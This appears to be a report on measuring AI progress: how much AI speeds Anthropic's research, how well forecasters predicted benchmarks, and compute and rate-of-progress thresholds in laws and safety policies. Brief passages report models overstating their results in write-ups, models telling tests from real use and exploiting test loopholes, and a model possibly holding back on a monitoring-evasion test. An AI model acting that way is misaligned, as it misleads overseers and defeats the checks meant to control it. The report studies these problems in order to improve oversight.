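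Tadepalli's formula for software progress gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. If AI quadruples research labour while experiment compute also quadruples, software progress is four times as fast, and labour supplies 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI's labour. Someone could reasonably credit AI with the extra compute too, because the company bought it in response to AI. But a regulator who wants to know what a limit on experiment compute would do needs to separate the two contributions.

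Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so that effective compute grows 24-fold. To double the pace on a logarithmic scale, effective compute must grow 576-fold (24 × 24) a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency must improve 144-fold a year, which is 2.8 times as fast as before on that scale.

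Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2.8 times as fast then takes about eight times as much labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times, and she suggests the current figure may be around ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

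Cotra compares this to giving every Anthropic researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. If AI has had such a large effect, there should be other signs of it within the company.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2025. Tom's Hardware adds that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

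Even if the new code is as good as the old, research involves other work. In July 2026, METR (2026) published a calculation by Thomas Kwa based on a standard economic formula:

research output = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1−β</sup>

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and code grows eightfold while other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8.

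The result depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If every project needs fixed amounts of both, even instant coding would at most double output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. The eightfold rise suggests that they can use at least some of the extra code, provided that it isn't just longer or worse.

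Kwa concludes that Anthropic's researchers gained more than a factor of two from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree. One objection is that easier coding may let people test more ideas without finding good ones more often. For example, a team that used to test two promising ideas a week might now test those two and fourteen weaker ones. It would produce eight times as much code, but its research might hardly speed up.

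The code figure is also hard to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress caused mainly by AI. Under Kwa's assumptions, eight times the code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, while the calculation based on Cotra's argument requires them to be about eight times as productive. Reaching that through code alone would take 64 times as much code. AI may now speed up other parts of research, or its effect may have grown rapidly between spring and October. If neither is true, METR's 80% is too high.

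Anthropic has also reported large gains on individual tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and most loosely specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, models have to speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results show a clear rise in capability, but a company that spends a tenth of its research time on such tasks could save at most that tenth by speeding them up.

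### Asking the researchers

Surveys can cover work that code counts miss, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, but people must estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The question also needs a precise meaning. Anthropic reported that its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but could do four hours of work in each hour, and considers an effect that large very unlikely. An employee could honestly report a fourfold gain on tasks done with Claude, but if those tasks used to take half the week, the whole week's work would go only 1.6 times as fast.

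Anthropic used a staff survey from February 2026 to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) said the results provided little evidence about that risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence such as its own tests. It recommended a larger survey with better wording and more detailed answer options.

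EconoTimes reports that by October, informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system included estimates as high as 12-fold. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. Cotra notes that the 12-fold figure is surprisingly close to her estimate of about tenfold, but her calculation allows such a wide range that the match only weakly supports either number.

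In September 2026, Anthropic proposed figures on automation, oversight and compute that could eventually reduce the need for such guesses. Lifland and colleagues describe an Anthropic chart showing how the share of research tasks at different levels of automation has changed over time. The chart is more informative than the share of code that Claude writes because it also includes other research work.

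The share of tasks AI does still doesn't measure speed. If AI does 90% of tasks but the remaining 10% used to take half the time, research can go at most twice as fast. The compute figures could help by showing how much compute Anthropic devotes to AI researchers compared with experiments. Outsiders currently can't check that division independently, because METR's planned review would have examined only the split between capability and safety work, and Anthropic cancelled it. The oversight measure is about whether people can still supervise AI's work, which is a separate concern.

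### A training method that AI couldn't match

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested research ability more directly by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

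The test measures what AI can do alone, while METR estimated how much faster people work with AI, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A researcher who has a good idea can use AI to write the code, run the experiments and find mistakes, even if the AI could not have had the idea. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

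The failure counts against the larger estimates of AI's effect. If AI can't find good new methods, people still have to, and that limits how much faster programming can speed up the whole project. Models that exaggerate their results also give people more to check. However, one training method is a small sample, and companies may be using stronger models internally.

### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

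Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, according to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

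In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

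METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Shortly before METR published the review, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that the company has already met it.

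Whether that is right depends partly on the baseline. Anthropic's progress since October 2025 is 1.9 times its earlier pace, but the figure is only 1.4 times when METR includes all developers. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI made a large contribution, so an unusually slow period at Anthropic would be the wrong comparison.

The condition about AI's role also leaves room for judgment. If AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, it hasn't caused a full doubling. But the condition requires only that the observed doubling be plausibly due to AI, and METR's guess of 80% could be enough to meet it.

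The measurements are too imprecise to show whether Anthropic is just above or just below the threshold. On AECI, speed-ups of 1.97 and 2 differ by less than half a point over a year, and METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

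## Which indicators have forecast AI progress well?

An indicator can describe past progress accurately and still forecast poorly. A fair test compares a forecast made only from data available up to some date with later results, and checks whether a simple rule would have done as well. The two usual rules are "no change", which repeats the latest value, and trend extrapolation, which extends the recent rise.

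Suppose a benchmark's best scores in three successive years are 20%, 30% and 40%. A forecaster predicts 45% for the fourth year, and the result is 48%. The forecaster missed by 3 points, which is better than predicting no change (40%, a miss of 8 points) but worse than extending the trend (50%, a miss of 2 points).

Epoch AI tested its eight curves on later data, but such tests are uncommon. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses.

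### Training compute against release date

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six ways of predicting benchmark scores. Two predict the score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four use one of those inputs to predict a general measure of capability, then convert that measure into a score with an S-shaped curve. The measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the weighted mix of benchmark scores that best separates the models.

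They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) for the best models of each period.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
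|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts from release date through PC-1 did best. Date probably has an advantage because it reflects better algorithms as well as growing compute. But the evidence is limited, since each period has only a few frontier models and some test periods lasted just two months. On the direct route, compute did slightly better than date. Pimpale and colleagues give no figure for the no-change rule, which might have done well over such short periods.

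Compute did better in another of their tests, which covered all the models instead of only the best and measured how well one known fact about a model predicts its scores. The typical error was 10.2 points for compute and 14.6 for release date. This makes sense, because a small model and a large one released on the same day are trained with different amounts of compute. Compute is therefore better for predicting differences between models, while date may be better for predicting how good the best model will be. David Owen's earlier test used only compute, so we can't tell from it whether date would have done better.

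### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They chose this method because release dates and Elo ratings are public for nearly all frontier models. They forecast the best scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity contests. They also forecast scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert.

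Around the same time, more than 400 people forecast end-of-2025 results in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the outcomes. The starting scores below include those OpenAI announced for its o3 model while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
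|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's median forecast was more accurate than the no-change rule on all five benchmarks. On the four scored in percentages, its average error was 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for the no-change rule. But on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, it was no more accurate than the release-date method, which fits a line through past results, so the respondents' judgment added little on those two benchmarks.

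On RE-Bench the survey did much better. Pimpale and colleagues assumed little effort to get the best out of each model and mostly used data from models that didn't reason at length. Their method forecast a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that score by the end of 2025, a year early. This was within the interval, but an interval of nearly eight years is likely to contain the right date and is of little use for planning. According to Apollo Research's summary of the paper, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, some of the researchers already thought the estimates were too conservative.

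Cybench scores also surprised the survey respondents. Some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly to the maximum, as benchmark scores often do once they start climbing, but progress was slower.

Some of these results are less exact than they look. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. OpenAI measured the starting FrontierMath score, while Epoch AI measured the final one. Epoch AI had earlier found a score of only about 19% for o3.

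### People have usually guessed too low

The 2025 survey was unusual in being roughly right. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13%, but it was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, but the result was about 67%.

A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities participants gave to AI developments that later happened.

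| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General caution doesn't explain these errors, because the same people overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon capture. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than predictions that assumed no change or extrapolated the trend. This is probably mostly due to the questions outside AI, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

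The institute now also runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a late 2025 survey about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems at the time, so the 2026 forecast was equivalent to solving two problems and GPT-5.2's score to solving five. The forecast was too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence that AI made four years of expected progress in a few weeks.

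The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, made in spring 2026, of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The original trend, doubling every seven months, would have produced 3.4 hours, while the 131-day doubling time that METR published in January would have produced nearly 6. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts may have applied an outdated growth rate to the right indicator.

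Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made a similar mistake in forecasts published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Extending the long-run trend in the 50% time horizon gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year, which she raised to 24 in case the trend had sped up. In March, after METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the time horizon would probably be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

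The November measurement of about one working week is well above Cotra's January forecast and well below her March one. Unless December brings a large jump, she will have overcorrected in March, based on a measurement with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She also forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to what its recent trend implied. The record reached 174 in November, a gain of 20 points compared with the 15 she forecast.

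Forecasters who expect rapid progress have sometimes guessed too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of its model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the project had originally shared, which contained an error.

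Extrapolation worked best during periods of steady progress and failed when the pace changed. It would have been a better default than most experts' intuition, provided the forecaster used recent data and allowed for the possibility that the pace might change again.

### Forecasting a score is not forecasting an event

The 2025 survey covered forecasts of both test scores and real-world events. A score forecast comes true when a model does well on the test, but a real-world event usually also requires people to use the model, pay for it or make a decision about it.

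| End of 2025 | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters who were roughly right about benchmarks expected half the revenue and three times the public concern that actually occurred. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Even if they had started from the correct figure, the threefold growth that many of them assumed would have produced only $19 billion.

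The respondents' 80% ranges were also less well calibrated for revenue. About 80% of such ranges should contain the answer. On average, 81% did for the five benchmarks, but 58% did for revenue. The good benchmark result is weaker evidence than the number of respondents suggests, because their hundreds of forecasts cover only five outcomes.

Cotra forecast that the same three companies would have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. OpenAI's latest annualised figure and Anthropic's third-quarter figure already total about $118 billion without xAI, so this forecast may be much closer.

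Some events depend on how a company applies its own rules. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. They had underestimated how much models could help people without expert knowledge. Nobody could score a similar question about persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category.

Cotra also chose ten practical tasks for 2026, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of mid-August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It was still far from able to organise a 100-guest wedding, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Overall, Cotra thought milestones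 were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with maths well ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. The tasks had to be easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

One of the harder predictions was that AI would write a paper good enough for a top maths or theoretical computer science journal. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some readers doubted that it could explain the results well enough to publish them. Cotra considered the prediction fulfilled in spirit. A forecaster could have been exactly right about AI's mathematical ability and still have been wrong about whether it would write a publishable paper.

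Predictions about the wider AI industry have a mixed record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the 59 predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions. The predictions are self-graded and mostly about events that would be unlikely by default, so the 53% hit rate isn't comparable with the accuracy of benchmark forecasts.

Short-term accuracy is also weak evidence of who is right about the long run. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of existential risk.

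### Why agreement can mislead

Three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were similar and all too high: 87% from Pimpale and colleagues, 88% from the survey, and 85% from *AI 2027* for a date six months earlier. All three started from much the same public scores and the same recent surge, so they were not independent evidence of fast progress.

Costa found this kind of dependence throughout the public evidence. Costa's audit covers 71 quantitative results up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 52 come from METR's time-horizon programme, and only six appeared in peer-reviewed publications. Costa labels 76% of the results "laboratory releases", but that category must include most of METR's results, so the label doesn't mean that AI companies produced them.

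Costa measures the concentration with the Herfindahl index, which squares each source's share of the results and adds up the squares. METR's share of 73.2% contributes 0.536, and the other 15 sources together add only 0.006. Dividing 1 by the total, 0.542, gives 1.85, so the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally large sources.

Results from one source can share errors. If n measurements have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

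n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifty-two measurements are equivalent to 8.5 independent ones if their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, and to about 2 if the correlation is 0.5. Errors are correlated when measurements share a flaw. For example, if METR overestimated how long people need for its hardest tasks, every strong model's time horizon would be too long, and testing more models wouldn't reveal the mistake.

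Different indicators can share data too. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark and also counts towards the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's AECI takes most of its models from Epoch AI's public data, and Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons for recent models. An error in FrontierMath that favoured newer models could therefore make several of these measures rise together.

Only seven systems in the audit have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which is too few to properly compare compute with release date as indicators for today's best agents. All seven are closed, because none of the 35 open-weight systems has a time horizon. Companies choose what to disclose, so these seven may not be typical.

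Changes to the tests are another problem. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, added 73 and updated 53. If all the updated tasks came from the original set, only 102 of the new version's 228 tasks carried over unchanged. Assuming similar noise and a similar range of scores, Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in how the two versions measure growth would take about 31 systems tested on both, but only seven were available. Cotra's January forecast started from a time horizon measured on version 1.0, and the November result comes from a set with still longer tasks, so part of her error may come from the change of tests.

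Costa recommends that several organisations repeatedly test the same group of open-weight models. Running METR's tasks on the 35 in the audit would raise the number of systems with both a compute figure and a time horizon from seven to 42. These models are less capable than the best closed ones, so the results might not apply to those. But a second organisation could rerun the tests to check whether the errors in METR's results were specific to METR.

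## Which indicators do laws and safety policies rely on, and do they work?

Laws that single out the most powerful AI models do so mainly by training compute, even though compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. The thresholds are 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the European Union and 10<sup>26</sup> in California and New York. AI companies' safety policies rely more on tests of dangerous abilities and, for AI research, on the pace of progress.

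### What each compute threshold triggers

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text with amendments up to 27 July 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) uses a threshold ten times as high and counts all the operations that go into a model, including reinforcement learning and other later training. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments bring it close to the California law.

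| Law | Threshold | Applies from | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | August 2025 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | January 2026 | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | January 2027 | Similar to California's |

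Both American laws impose more requirements on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. In California, these companies must also publish a safety framework, update it annually, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). In New York, they must also file disclosure statements with a state office. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of that size.

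None of the three laws prohibits companies from training models above its threshold. The developer of a harmless model that is wrongly classified as risky therefore has to do some testing and paperwork, which is a much smaller harm than could result from missing a dangerous model.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers can count compute, and they usually know the total before training begins. A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run on Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for three months, and cost roughly $100 million to $200 million. A company has to plan a run that large, whereas it can't run benchmarks until the model exists. The EU uses this advantage by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross its compute threshold.

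A compute threshold also lets developers of smaller models see that they are exempt without running any tests. A university that trains a model with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, for example, is far below the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Lawmakers set that threshold to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

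Training cost would be a worse threshold than compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the RAISE Act originally applied only to models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. If compute gets 30% cheaper each year, the run described above costs about half as much after two years. Most runs of that size would then have fallen outside the law, although the models would be no less capable. New York dropped the cost test when it adopted California's definition.

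### How a fixed threshold ages

If a capability takes C<sub>0</sub> FLOP to reach today, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> / g<sup>t</sup>

The table shows the result for a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today, using the two main estimates of yearly efficiency gains.

| Years from now | Threefold gains | Sixfold gains |
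|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach the capability falls below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months. If it improves threefold a year, this takes just over two years. The table may exaggerate the fall, because some efficiency gains appear only at large scale, but the compute needed is clearly falling.

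By early 2025, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already come close to OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. Yet DeepSeek's 2.8 million chip-hours amount to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation, less than half the EU threshold for training compute.

The American threshold now misses some frontier models too. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so they don't meet California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic still has duties under SB 53 if any of its models crossed the threshold, as its largest ones may have. But Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using that much compute on one model, and such a developer could avoid both American laws entirely.

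The EU threshold, by contrast, is too broad because it still covers GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and is now far behind the best models.

Regulators can't fix both faults by changing a single threshold. They would have to lower it three- to sixfold each year to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, but raise it about fourfold each year, in line with the largest training runs, to catch only the most advanced models. Two thresholds that started at the same level and followed these rules would be at least 140 times apart after two years. The AI Act's explanatory text, posted online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjustments to reflect both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only a few leading developers.

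### Updating the threshold, or going around it

The AI Act lets the Commission change a bad threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it would fall by another factor of 2.4 during those six months.

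The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users. The Commission could have used this power to designate a model like R1. But it would have to wait until after training for most of this evidence, and until customers start using the model for some of it.

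*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company whose model exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose none. This is fair to developers whose large models are mediocre, but it also rewards companies for making their models look weak.

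California is slower to adapt. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that lawmakers removed a power that would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's technology department recommends changes to the legislature each year, so an update needs a new law. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and could act sooner if that power extends to the definition of a frontier model.

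The $500 million revenue test is easy to check, but it measures whether a company can afford regulation rather than what its models can do. A well-funded lab that sells nothing could train the world's most capable model and face only the lighter duties.

Capability tests address the danger more directly. New York will require large developers to define thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). But each company writes its own thresholds, and they differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three developers' cyberattack policies. OpenAI's thresholds depended on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm it would be expected to cause, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold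 but not Google DeepMind's.

Test results are also becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Compute works best as an easy first filter, with a threshold low enough that few dangerous models fall below it. Capability tests then determine which models need strict rules.

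### Thresholds on the rate of progress

Some policies are meant to detect when AI starts to accelerate its own development. OpenAI's 2025 policy sets its threshold at a "generational" improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's policy refers to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, and Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose a test that all three companies could accept, which a model would meet if it made AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

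To make this measurable, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate the rate of improvement between a company's successive best models:

r = (C<sub>new</sub> − C<sub>old</sub>) / (t<sub>new</sub> − t<sub>old</sub>)

C is a model's score and t is its release date. The rate r is divided by a baseline rate, r<sub>0</sub>, from a fixed earlier period. A moving baseline would rise with a steady acceleration, which might then never count as a break. A company crosses the threshold if r/r<sub>0</sub> is at least 5 and the two models being compared were released at least three months apart. If releases are more frequent, the comparison uses an older model.

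Their worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, for which they read scores off a chart of Anthropic's own version of the index.

| Comparison | Gain | Time between releases | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 points | 357 days | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 points | 134 days | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 points | 61 days | 53.9 | 3.3 |

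Mythos Preview scored 161 and would have needed about 175 to cross the threshold. The last comparison wouldn't count anyway because it covers only two months.

The one advantage of the high bar is that noise is unlikely to trigger it. If one score were three points too low and the next three points too high, the multiple measured over three months would be about 1.5 too high. That could make a multiple of 3.5 look like 5, but it couldn't push normal progress over the bar.

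The fivefold threshold may be too high to be useful, though. Anterola and colleagues treat Anthropic's threshold as compatible with theirs because a year at double speed and three months at five times the speed both bring one extra year of progress. But a company that doubled its pace and kept it up would gain an extra year every year without ever reaching the fivefold threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, also falls below it.

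A company could also avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release. If a new model gains 21 points in three months, the multiple is 5.1. If the company releases it a month later, the multiple drops to 3.9, even though staff may have used the model throughout. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models from when they become available inside the company, a date outsiders can't observe without an audit.

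A model's test score also reflects research done before the model existed, so any speed-up the model causes appears only in its successors' scores. Anterola and colleagues regard this as a reason every company should be willing to accept the threshold, but it gives regulators a late warning. The index also can't show whether AI caused an acceleration. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for a jump in compute, and argue that much faster progress might justify extra precautions whatever the cause.

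### Kaplan's combination of measures

"Pacing" proposals go further than reporting rules by aiming to slow AI development until people can oversee it. Kaplan made one in reply to Pachocki's suggested limits on pretraining loss. According to oaoage, it combines measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each measure covers part of the danger Kaplan wants to prevent, which is AI improving itself without human oversight.

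Outsiders could verify the first measure if it were a public index and they could test unreleased models, but Anthropic's own index relies mostly on private benchmarks. A company near a limit could also lower its model's score by giving it little inference compute, so the rules would have to specify how much to use in testing.

A high score on a test of whether a model can evade monitoring is a clear warning, but a low score is less reassuring because a model that recognised the test might hold back. The third measure, overall speed-up, is the hardest to verify. Even with access to internal data, METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from about 1.3 to 3.

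How a law or policy combines its measures matters as much as which measures it uses. Suppose each measure detects real danger 80% of the time, gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule for stopping | Chance of catching real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure crosses its limit | 99% | 27% |
| All three cross their limits | 51% | 0.1% |

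The first rule is better for avoiding a catastrophe, but companies would have a strong reason to argue for the second. Under either rule, the first two measures could give early warning, because a lab can test a model before using it widely. The research speed-up becomes visible only after months of use.

### Disclosing where the compute goes

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, for example every two weeks. A company would log each job on its chips, classify it by purpose, and convert different chips into a common unit. An outside auditor would check the result. Once disclosure works, companies could pace themselves by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable.

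| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capability | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer use that feeds back into training. Including it, the share that improves capability falls from 66% to 20%.

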